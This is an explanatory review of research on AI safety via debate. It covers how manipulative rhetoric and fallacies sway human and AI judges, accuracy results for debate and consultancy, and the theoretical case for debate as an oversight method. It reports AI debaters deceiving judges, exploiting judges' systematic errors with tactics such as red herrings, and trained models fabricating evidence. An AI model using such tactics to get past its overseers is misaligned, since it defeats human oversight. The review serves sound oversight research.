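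If one side had argued that the colonel's clumsiness at dinner proved he was careless about everything, the other side could not have replied that one evening is weak evidence about his character. It also could not have corrected a straw man, because its rebuttal was written before the straw man.

This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the rhetoric, because if both sides had changed, nobody could tell which change moved the judges. But the design doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that rhetoric can influence judgments "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond." They found that a competing case for another suspect does not cancel out manipulative rhetoric, though they didn't test whether a rebuttal aimed at the rhetoric would. They also had no condition without an opponent, so we can't tell whether the competing case weakened the effect.

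Research on misinformation gives some reason to expect direct answers to help. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* compares corrections that supply the right facts with corrections that explain the misleading technique. In the earlier findings it reviews, explaining the technique worked equally well before and after people saw the misinformation, but supplying facts failed if the misinformation came afterwards. A debater who explains what is wrong with a false dilemma may therefore do better than one who only repeats the evidence. But a debater who wants to win could also accuse an honest opponent of a fallacy that isn't there.

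The obvious next experiment would show some judges the original rebuttal and others a rebuttal written in response to the fallacious speech. If the new rebuttals completely removed a 7-point shift, the experiment would need roughly 700 judges per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Did the screening exaggerate the effect?

Six AI models judged each manipulative dialogue and its plain version. Liu and colleagues kept a dialogue only if at least one model switched toward the manipulative side and none switched away, and regenerated the rest. The human judges never saw the attempts that had failed on the AI judges, so the shift may be larger than it would be with unselected manipulative speeches.

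The screen was fairly lenient, though. Ten of the 16 fallacious dialogues changed the verdict of only one model out of six, and a single switch can happen by chance. Selecting dialogues this way also partly resembles training that rewards winning, which would reinforce the speeches that work and discard the others.

A second screen may have made the fallacies subtler. An AI judge scored each side on six qualities, including its evidence and its logic, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30. A speech built around a fallacy could pass only if the fallacy was quite well hidden or the AI judge overlooked it.

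The debaters also used these tactics because the researchers told them to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether models would learn such tactics in training. The courtroom experiment described earlier suggests that models can learn to fabricate and coerce, but it doesn't establish whether they would learn to use fallacies.

### Does noticing the manipulation protect a judge?

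After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed biased debating, which side seemed more biased, and what kind of bias it was. Of the 297 who had read a manipulative debate, 88 (30 percent) correctly named the manipulative side. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Only 33 judges (11 percent) identified the tactic. They chose the manipulative side 46 percent of the time, but this group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

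Fallacies were especially hard to spot. Among the 76 people who judged fallacious debates, 18 correctly named the side that used fallacies and six identified the tactic. About 54 percent said they noticed some bias, but so did 49 percent of people who read a plain debate.

The study can't show whether noticing the bias protected judges or accounts for the 15-point difference at all, because they answered these questions after they had decided. Someone who has just voted against a side may be more inclined to call it biased. That would also fit the figures, since 37 percent of judges who had voted against the manipulative side named it as the more biased one, compared with 24 percent of those who had voted for it.

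Experiments with mock jurors provide better evidence that suspicion can change a verdict. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* describes two studies in which mock jurors heard incriminating evidence that the law required them to ignore. In one, a defense attorney questioned the motives of the newspapers that had printed it. In the other, the attorney objected to the testimony and questioned why the prosecutor had introduced it. Conviction rates then resembled those of jurors who had never heard the evidence. Both warnings came from the opposing side, a kind of reply missing from the detective debates. But inadmissible evidence may be true and relevant, so ignoring it is a different skill from spotting a bad inference.

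Noticing the manipulation did not make the detective-story judges more accurate. Those who correctly identified the manipulative side reached the right verdict 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the others. This is because the study was designed so that the manipulative side was right in half of the debates, which made rejecting it no better than guessing.

Judges who said they were familiar with the tactic used in their debate chose the manipulative side just as often as those who weren't. Experience judging or taking part in debates did not consistently protect judges either. More confident judges were, if anything, slightly more likely to side with the manipulator. This suggests that teaching people the names of fallacies may not protect them, although the judges rated their own familiarity and nobody tested it.

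### The first speaker's advantage

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, 75 percent versus 32 percent. Judges also chose the manipulative side more often when it spoke first (67 percent) than when it spoke second (50 percent), as one would expect if they favored the first speaker.

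The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which Liu and colleagues consider balanced. But each story always used the same order, so the apparent advantage of speaking first could come from the two stories in which that accuser spoke first being easier.

Votes on the mystery website provide a rough check on whether the stories differed in difficulty. Among readers who voted for one of the two suspects, 84 and 53 percent chose the culprit in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 58 and 86 percent did in the other two. Judging by these votes, the two pairs of stories were about equally hard, so an effect of speaking order is plausible. The check is rough because the website's readers had the whole story, while the judges saw only what the debaters chose to tell them.

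Carro and colleagues, however, cite earlier evidence that judges can favor the *second* speaker when debaters take turns. They avoided the problem by having both debaters write at the same time and by running each debate in both orders. These precautions are easy to take, and they work whichever speaker judges tend to favor.

### Physical evidence and checklists

About two thirds of the judges explained their verdicts, and the researchers sorted 242 explanations by the main reason given. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges toward physical evidence might help them.

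Almost all of this advantage comes from the necklace story, where judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases and the others in 4 of 16. But the physical clue that points to the thief in that story is the marks from Fiona's heels, so a judge who cites them has nearly solved the case. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others, at 63 percent against 76. Only three judges cited it in the remaining two stories. Judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the manipulative side 69 percent of the time, so it didn't protect them from the rhetoric.

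Liu and colleagues also propose borrowing checklists from the courts. Before deciding, a debate judge would assess the evidence for each side, the logic of its arguments and its answers to the opponent's points. The researchers write that such methods have made court judges' decisions more consistent, but much of the legal research behind the idea recommends checklists without testing them on judges.

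*Right from the Start* (2011) reports on a "benchcard" for the first hearing in child protection cases, which three family courts in the United States piloted after training judges to use it. According to the National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges (NCJFCJ), early research found that judges with the card discussed more topics, inquired more thoroughly and more often placed children with a parent or relative. When the NCJFCJ followed the cases for longer, it found that the card had little effect on later hearings or final outcomes.

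A checklist can change what judges pay attention to. The family court studies don't show that it makes judges right more often, partly because a placement decision has no known correct answer. Detective debates do have one, so they are a good place to test a checklist. The test should also include plain debates, because judges already raised false alarms about those, and a list of fallacies to look for could lead them to raise more.

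## Do debates lead judges to the truth despite persuasive false arguments?

In the detective-story experiment, the manipulative side had the right answer half the time, so the results can't show whether ordinary debates make judges more accurate. For oversight, the most important measure is how often judges reach the right answer when both sides use whatever arguments they can find, fallacious or not. When judges could not see the evidence, debate usually made them more accurate than listening to one advocate did. When they could see it or already knew the facts, the results ranged from clear gains to losses in accuracy.

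### Debates about stories the judge can't read

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science fiction stories. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, during which they could search the story. For some questions they also saw short passages the writers picked out, and for others both the passages and the arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

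One possible reason was that the two writers never answered each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added written rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 72.2 percent of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8 percent without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues then kept the story from the judges entirely. Judges started out close to 50-50 on almost every question, and they were right in 84 percent of debates between people and 74 percent of consultancies.

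Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a similar result with AI debaters. Their main experiment worked like this:

1. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and receive opposite answers. The judge sees only the question and the two answers.
2. Each debater drafts 16 versions of its argument, and another model picks the most persuasive one.
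3. Software compares each quotation with the story and marks exact matches as verified. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotes.
4. After three rounds of up to 150 words per debater, the judge chooses an answer and states a confidence level.

Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time with debate, 54 percent with consultancy and 48 percent with no help.

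The difference from the 2022 results is most likely due to the judges' access to the story. Judges who can't read the text depend entirely on the debaters for information, while those who can search it for five minutes may learn little from the debate. The experiments also used different debaters and judges, so access may not explain the whole difference.

### What verified quotes can and can't do

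Khan and colleagues tested how much the verified quotes contribute by running debates in which the debaters could use only quotes, only their own words, or both. Model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotes, less accurate when they saw both, and least accurate when they saw only the debaters' own words.

So the prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Some of that may have come from fallacies, but a debater can also use prose to misdescribe the plot, and the researchers did not separate the two effects. They kept the prose in their main experiment because people find it more natural to read.

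Khan and colleagues warn that their results hold only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is correct. Even when labels showed which quotes were verified, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions to distrust them.

### Were fallacies behind the wrong verdicts?

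In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges gave 953 verdicts, of which 161 were wrong. They were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts, and Michael and colleagues did the same for their debates between people. The table gives the share of wrong debate verdicts to which each cause contributed. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because a verdict can have several causes.

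| Cause of the wrong verdict | AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side used the evidence poorly | 67% | 46% |
| Correct side did not properly answer its opponent | 26% | 21% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed a clear point | 25% | 38% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 5% | 29% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% | not listed |
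| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | not listed | 8% |

In debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer argued poorly, often failing to quote a line from the story that would have settled the question. In consultancies, the main problem was that judges couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 74 percent of the wrong verdicts in the AI experiment and 52 percent in the human one.

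This suggests that fallacies were not the main obstacle, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. The categories mostly describe what the correct side or the judge did badly, and neither list includes fallacies by the winning side. Suppose a debater draws a hasty generalization from two real quotes and wins because the opponent never quotes the line that refutes it. The researchers would probably have recorded this as the opponent's poor use of evidence. The 8 percent for rhetoric and style is only about two debates.

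Judges reached the wrong verdict in 12 percent of the AI debates, so fallacies misled them into a wrong verdict in at most 12 percent. Finding the actual share would require marking the fallacies on both sides in every transcript, including those where the judge was right. Fallacies in the debates judges got wrong would mean little if the other debates contained just as many.

### Were the liars good enough?

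Accuracy could also be high because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The researchers made this less common by choosing the most tempting wrong answers and adjusting the prompts. In an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent). Human consultants lied much more convincingly, deceiving the judge 40 percent of the time.

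Khan and colleagues found that judges in debates reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, at least within the range they tested. They varied persuasiveness by using models of different strength and changing how many drafts each debater could choose from. Accuracy rose because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, it helped the wrong side more, and accuracy fell.

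This is probably the most encouraging result for debate in these experiments. But picking the best of 16 drafts is mild optimization compared with reinforcement learning, which taught the courtroom prosecutors to fabricate evidence. The models also date from 2023, and today's models are far more persuasive.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions, as they rarely do about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who assessed factual claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds and cited sources, and the judge could question them.

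Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged at 60 percent. Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6 percent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

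It was less clear that debate corrected mistakes better than consultancy. Judges who were very sure of a wrong answer corrected it 33 percent of the time after a debate and 42 percent after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Skeptics also improved after debates, but the 4.7-point advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant. Because 68 people gave all 896 verdicts, the effective sample is smaller than 896.

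Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. These judges were much less accurate when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, while debates produced steadier results.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and then answered alone, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy.

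The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. Of the 92 judges, 38 were correct on their first answer and 53 on their second. If all of them had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, accuracy would still have risen from 41 percent to about 50 percent. The final score is also not clearly better than guessing, since chance would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six.

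The evidence is stronger when these judges are combined with others who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Of these roughly 220 people, 61.3 percent answered correctly after the debate, clearly above chance. Debate seems to help people here, though less than it did with hidden stories and verified quotes.

### When the judge is a model that knows the facts

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other large models barely changed. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate's benefits may not extend to weaker AI supervisors, but most of these models could already answer the questions correctly and had little room to improve.

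The result for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, is more worrying. Its accuracy fell from 72.3 percent before the debates to 47.5 percent afterwards, about chance level, even though a strong model argued for the right answer in every debate. The false arguments may have persuaded it more than the correct ones, or it may have been unable to follow the debates and answered almost at random.

The table compares the main accuracy results so far. The last column shows how often judges were right without advocates, or before hearing from them.

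| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable stories, two rounds (Parrish and colleagues) | People | 72% | not tested | 75% |
| Hidden stories, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 debaters (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 Turbo debaters (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
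| Same | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | People | 70% | 60% | 63% before debate, 61% before consultancy |
| Science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | People | 58% | 49% | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 77% | 85% before debate, 84% before consultancy |
| Same | GPT-5.2 | 90% | not tested | 85% |

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in tests covering mathematics, coding, logic and reading. According to Carro and colleagues, when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little more accurate than asking the judge directly. It could even reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them.

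### How capable does the judge have to be?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines what makes debate work when the judge can see everything. A strong model solved a coding problem or logic puzzle, a second copy said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic had no assigned side, so the experiment tests whether an independent critic helps and provides less evidence about whether judges can resist a determined liar.

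The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a longer write-up, adds mathematics as a subject and reports gains in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. In those five, accuracy was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy.

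Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability threshold for the judge. However, judges' ability to solve the problems doesn't predict which judges benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles but gained 10.8 points from debate, while the small Qwen3-4B could solve 52 percent of the coding problems and gained almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B benefited in mathematics but not in coding.

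Two narrower conditions explain the coding and logic results better: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the sample of transcripts the researchers read, judges in the successful pairs did their own checking in at least 91 percent of the debates they judged correctly. For gpt-oss-20B on coding problems, the figure was 82 percent in consultancies but only 31 percent in debates. Once a critic had spoken, gpt-oss-20B tended to summarize the two sides and pick one.

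Even the better judges may rely heavily on the critic. In one successful pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic's mistakes were probably on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's assessment without checking it, and a critic with a reason to mislead would easily fool such a judge.

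They also found that rebuttals made no difference, as Arnesen and colleagues had found with their trained debaters. Model judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did best after only one or two rounds. This matters because debaters would use rebuttals to expose each other's fallacies. In these experiments, debate seems to have helped mostly by giving the judge a second opinion or more evidence. Rebuttals may matter more when the debaters are skilled people. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

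### Panels and voting

Several judges can do better than one. Khan and colleagues combined up to six human verdicts on each question and raised accuracy in debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. The best method was weighted voting, which adds up the judges' confidence in each answer. If one judge chooses oxygen with 90 percent confidence and two choose silicon with 40 percent each, oxygen wins by 90 to 80, although it would have lost a simple vote.

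Weighted voting was also the most accurate method for human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debates and 65.3 percent afterwards. The researchers calculated these figures from answers that people had already given, so no group voted. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before people talked to each other and 62.2 percent after.

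Voting helps only if most judges tend to be right and make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time reach the right majority verdict 65 percent of the time. If a clever fallacy lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Carro and colleagues also set up discussions among AI judges instructed to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone held the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for judges in the minority were 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

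Wrong positions may be more persuasive in panels where every judge is the same model, but the evidence is weak. The difference was not significant in a test that accounted for the judges' confidence (*p* = 0.22), and the models may have played a stubborn believer more faithfully when the belief was false. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

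### Why a few fact-checks can backfire

A small experiment in 2026 found that judges can become less accurate when they are allowed to check some claims for themselves. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, using a description that the judge couldn't read. The judge could ask another model with access to the description whether particular statements were true. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

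| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Most of the larger judge's errors came from faulty checks. In one case, the judge asked a checking model whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text confirmed the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the checking model answered "no," which made an honest debater appear to be lying. A better checking model might prevent such errors.

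The smaller judge's mistakes have more to do with fallacies. In about 80 percent of the debates it judged correctly without fact checks but incorrectly with them, it had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then concluded that the debater's whole case was stronger. This is a red herring, and checking facts made it more effective. When the larger judge could ask 20 questions, the dishonest side won none of 39 debates, but with so few debates, its true win rate could be as high as 9 percent.

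People's own research can also mislead them. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after looking for information online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Better than what?

Debate's measured advantage also depends on what it is compared with, and consultancy is a deliberately weak baseline. On questions that Arnesen and colleagues classed as hard, the judge was right 65.7 percent of the time with debate, 62.0 percent with two separate consultants and 56.7 percent with one. As in their overall results, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides.

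A judge can also do worse with a one-sided advocate than with no arguments. In the mathematics test by Elasky and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 with debate, 0.68 with consultancy, and 0.75 when it saw only the solution. These are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. Debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided advocate, but it did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

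Recchia and colleagues suggest a tougher comparison, simply accepting the AI system's answer. They told people that the system was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage for the simple oversight methods they tested. In one of the two studies in their 2025 preprint, however, showing people arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the system had got wrong.

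A calculation shows why this comparison is hard to beat. Suppose a system answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and a judge who reads a debate about each answer classifies 84 percent of right answers and 84 percent of wrong ones correctly, the overall accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured. Following the judge's verdicts gives 84 percent accuracy, and accepting every answer gives 90 percent. Even when the judge rejects an answer, it is still more likely right than wrong:

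chance that a rejected answer is wrong = (0.10 × 0.84) / (0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.16) ≈ 37%

The debates would still be useful, because about 2 percent of the answers the judge accepts would be wrong, compared with 10 percent of all answers. Overseers in this position should treat a rejection as a reason to examine the answer more closely, not as proof that the other side was right.

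## What do biased judges do to the theoretical case for debate?

The accuracy figures above mostly come from debaters with little or no training to win over their judge. The theoretical case for debate concerns debaters who have had such training and have found the arguments that work best. It predicts that these arguments will be honest if the judge can recognize a flaw once someone points it out, but fallacies put that condition in doubt.

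### The 2018 argument, premise by premise

Irving and colleagues relied on three main premises:

1. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims.
2. A false answer has a flaw somewhere, and an honest opponent can find it and point it out.
3. The judge recognizes the flaw once the opponent has pointed it out, and decides accordingly.

If all three hold, a debater with a false answer loses to a capable opponent. Honesty is then the winning strategy, so training debaters to win should make them honest.

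Their example is a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither lists every argument about the two places, but if both are good debaters, each has chosen their strongest, so this exchange is evidence of how the others would have gone.

Short debates can work this way only if exposing one flaw is enough to win. Competitive debating has nearly the opposite rule, since it penalizes speakers who leave any opposing point unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might find the one-flaw rule unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one.

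### What the complexity analogy assumes about the judge

To show how much a limited judge could learn from a debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm *H* that can do only quick checks. ("Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) On its own, *H* can solve only the problems in the class P. If a debater hands it a proof to check, it can settle the larger class NP. With one statement *x* by Alice about question *q* and one reply *y* by Bob, Alice wins if

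there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where 1 means that the judge accepts her answer. Each extra turn extends the range of problems. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead *H* to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 20 rounds, a single number remains for the judge to test.

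This works because *H* never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the judge thinks 91 is prime, though it is 7 × 13, and is right about every other number. Alice can now claim that there are 78,499 primes and count 91 among them. Bob picks the faulty half every time and leads the judge to 91, but the judge rules for Alice. If Alice gives the true count instead, a dishonest Bob can lead the judge to 91 and win. The judge's error about one number in a million is enough to make a false answer win, even though the game is zero-sum and Bob can find every flaw.

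### Which premise do fallacies attack?

Sometimes a fallacy succeeds because the opponent fails to expose it. That is a failure of premise 2, and better debaters could fix it. It is more serious for the theory when the opponent exposes the fallacy but the judge doesn't give this enough weight, which is a failure of premise 3.

For example, a debater might argue that a school must either require uniforms or accept bullying over clothes. The opponent points out that schools can also punish bullying directly. The judge agrees, but still feels that the side against uniforms cares less about bullied children. More skilled debaters would not solve this problem, and might make it worse by finding more arguments that influence the judge even after they are refuted.

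Irving and colleagues raised a related worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggested choosing better judges, training them, taking a majority vote, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. They did not claim to know whether ordinary people were good enough judges, and treated premise 3 as something to test.

### Why random mistakes matter less than systematic ones

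Debate can work with imperfect judges. Suppose a judge loses concentration in 30 percent of debates and guesses, but otherwise always picks the right answer. Over 1,000 debates, the judge will be right about 850 times. The dishonest side wins 15 percent of the time whatever arguments it uses, so it can't learn to do better. The lapses shrink the honest side's advantage and slow training, but honesty is still the better strategy.

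Another judge never loses concentration but always falls for a false dilemma, even after the opponent exposes it. If the dishonest side uses false dilemmas in 5 percent of debates at first, the judge is right 950 times in 1,000 and would look better than the first judge in an accuracy test. But a false dilemma wins every time and every other dishonest argument loses, so training rewards false dilemmas. Once the dishonest side uses them in half of its debates, the judge is right only 500 times in 1,000, and its accuracy keeps falling as they become more common.

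This kind of concentration appeared in a small experiment in the 2018 proposal. Two programs debated which handwritten digit was in a picture. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of the digit, which the debaters took turns revealing. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent with debate, as long as the lying debater had to commit to one false digit in advance.

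When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. Debate made it much more accurate overall, but the lies that still worked were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably to blame, because debaters could reveal only white pixels, so an honest one could not show a black spot where an 8 would have been white.

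*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of the same effect in AI-written safety research, arguing that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and colleagues, which warns that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggests that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

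### A game in which both sides gain from fallacies

A fallacy doesn't have to win every time for training to reward it. Suppose the honest side wins 60 percent of debates when both sides argue plainly. Suppose also that a fallacious style adds 8.6 points to the win rate of whoever uses it, which is the average shift that Liu and colleagues found for manipulative rhetoric in their detective debates. If the two effects cancel when both sides use fallacies, the honest side wins this often:

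| | Dishonest side argues plainly | Dishonest side uses fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest side argues plainly** | 60% | 51.4% |
| **Honest side uses fallacies** | 68.6% | 60% |

Each side wins more often when it uses fallacies, whether or not its opponent does. Fallacies raise the honest side's win rate from 60 to 68.6 percent against an opponent that doesn't use them, and from 51.4 to 60 percent against one that does. For the dishonest side, the same rates rise from 40 to 48.6 percent and from 31.4 to 40 percent. Each gain of 8.6 percentage points amounts to about 860 extra wins over 10,000 training debates, so training would push both sides toward fallacies.

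When both sides have switched to fallacies, the honest side wins 60 percent of the time, the same as at the start. A developer who tracked only the judge's accuracy would not notice that the arguments had become worse. Making only the honest side argue plainly would lower accuracy to 51.4 percent, so a ban on fallacies would have to apply to both sides.

The game rewards bad reasoning but not false answers. The honest side wins more than half of the debates in every cell, so a debater free to choose an answer would still do best to choose the true one. The margin is small, though. If the honest side won only 55 percent of debates in which both sides argued plainly, it would win 46.4 percent when only its opponent used fallacies.

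No experiment has tested the 60 percent baseline or the assumption that the effects cancel. Liu and colleagues gave manipulative rhetoric to only one side at a time, and their result for fallacies alone was inconclusive.

Fallacies might well help one side more than the other. If they added 12 percentage points to the dishonest side's win rate and 5 to the honest side's, each side would still gain from using them, but when both did, the honest side's win rate would fall from 60 to 53 percent. If the numbers were reversed, the honest side's win rate would rise to 67 percent. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasive skill helped the honest side more in their debates, but they didn't measure the effect of fallacies.

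A judge who punished fallacies could change the incentive. Irving and colleagues suggested instructing judges to penalize misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. But the judge would first have to accept that the statement was misleading, so this remedy also depends on premise 3.

### Test the people first

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) responded to these doubts by proposing to study human judges before relying on them. They described debate as an amplifier. It could help a biased judge reach conclusions beyond their unaided ability if they were willing to adjust when someone revealed the bias, but a judge who readily accepted misleading evidence would teach the debaters to supply it. Irving and Askell warned that a person picked at random might be vulnerable to convincing fallacies, "leading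 AI to employ such reasoning."

This suggests that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and does harm below it. Majority voting has a similar threshold, since it helps only when most judges tend to be right. Irving and Askell called the threshold for debate an intuition and noted that it might differ from question to question, so even strong judges could fall below it on some topics.

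Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play all three roles. The researchers would know the true answer, the debaters would know more than the judge, and the false answer would have to be plausible. The debaters would also need practice, because an untrained liar might lose a debate that a skilled one would win. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges," just as forecasting tournaments had identified unusually good forecasters.

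In an informal trial, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who chose the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question, not because of rhetoric. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in the next debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

Researchers have since run many of the experiments that Irving and Askell called for, including those with hidden stories. These experiments can reveal weaknesses that today's debaters can exploit, but a more capable debater might find others. The experiments also have to use questions with known answers, while debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known.

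The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has turned the 2019 questions into a research agenda. One proposal is to give more weight to judges who express more confidence. This would help with random errors if confident judges are more often right, but it could make a systematic error worse if the fallacy that misleads judges also makes them more confident.

### What prover-estimator debate fixes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addressed a different weakness, which concerns premise 2. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both debaters know is flawed, though nobody can find the flaw.

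For example, Alice might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows one of the ten claims is false. But to find which one, he would have to factor the number, which may take far more computing power than he has. Under the original rules he has to attack one claim, and he will probably pick a true one and lose.

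In the new protocol, which Guan and Hou later tried to train, Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for the smaller claims that Alice, the prover, makes. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim down further, and Bob estimates again. Alice gains points if the new estimates show that she was right about his error and loses points if they show the opposite. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim.

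In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true. That implies that Alice's main claim is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 points. She gains little from an error that small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator needs only a limited amount of extra computing power to keep a dishonest prover from beating it on average.

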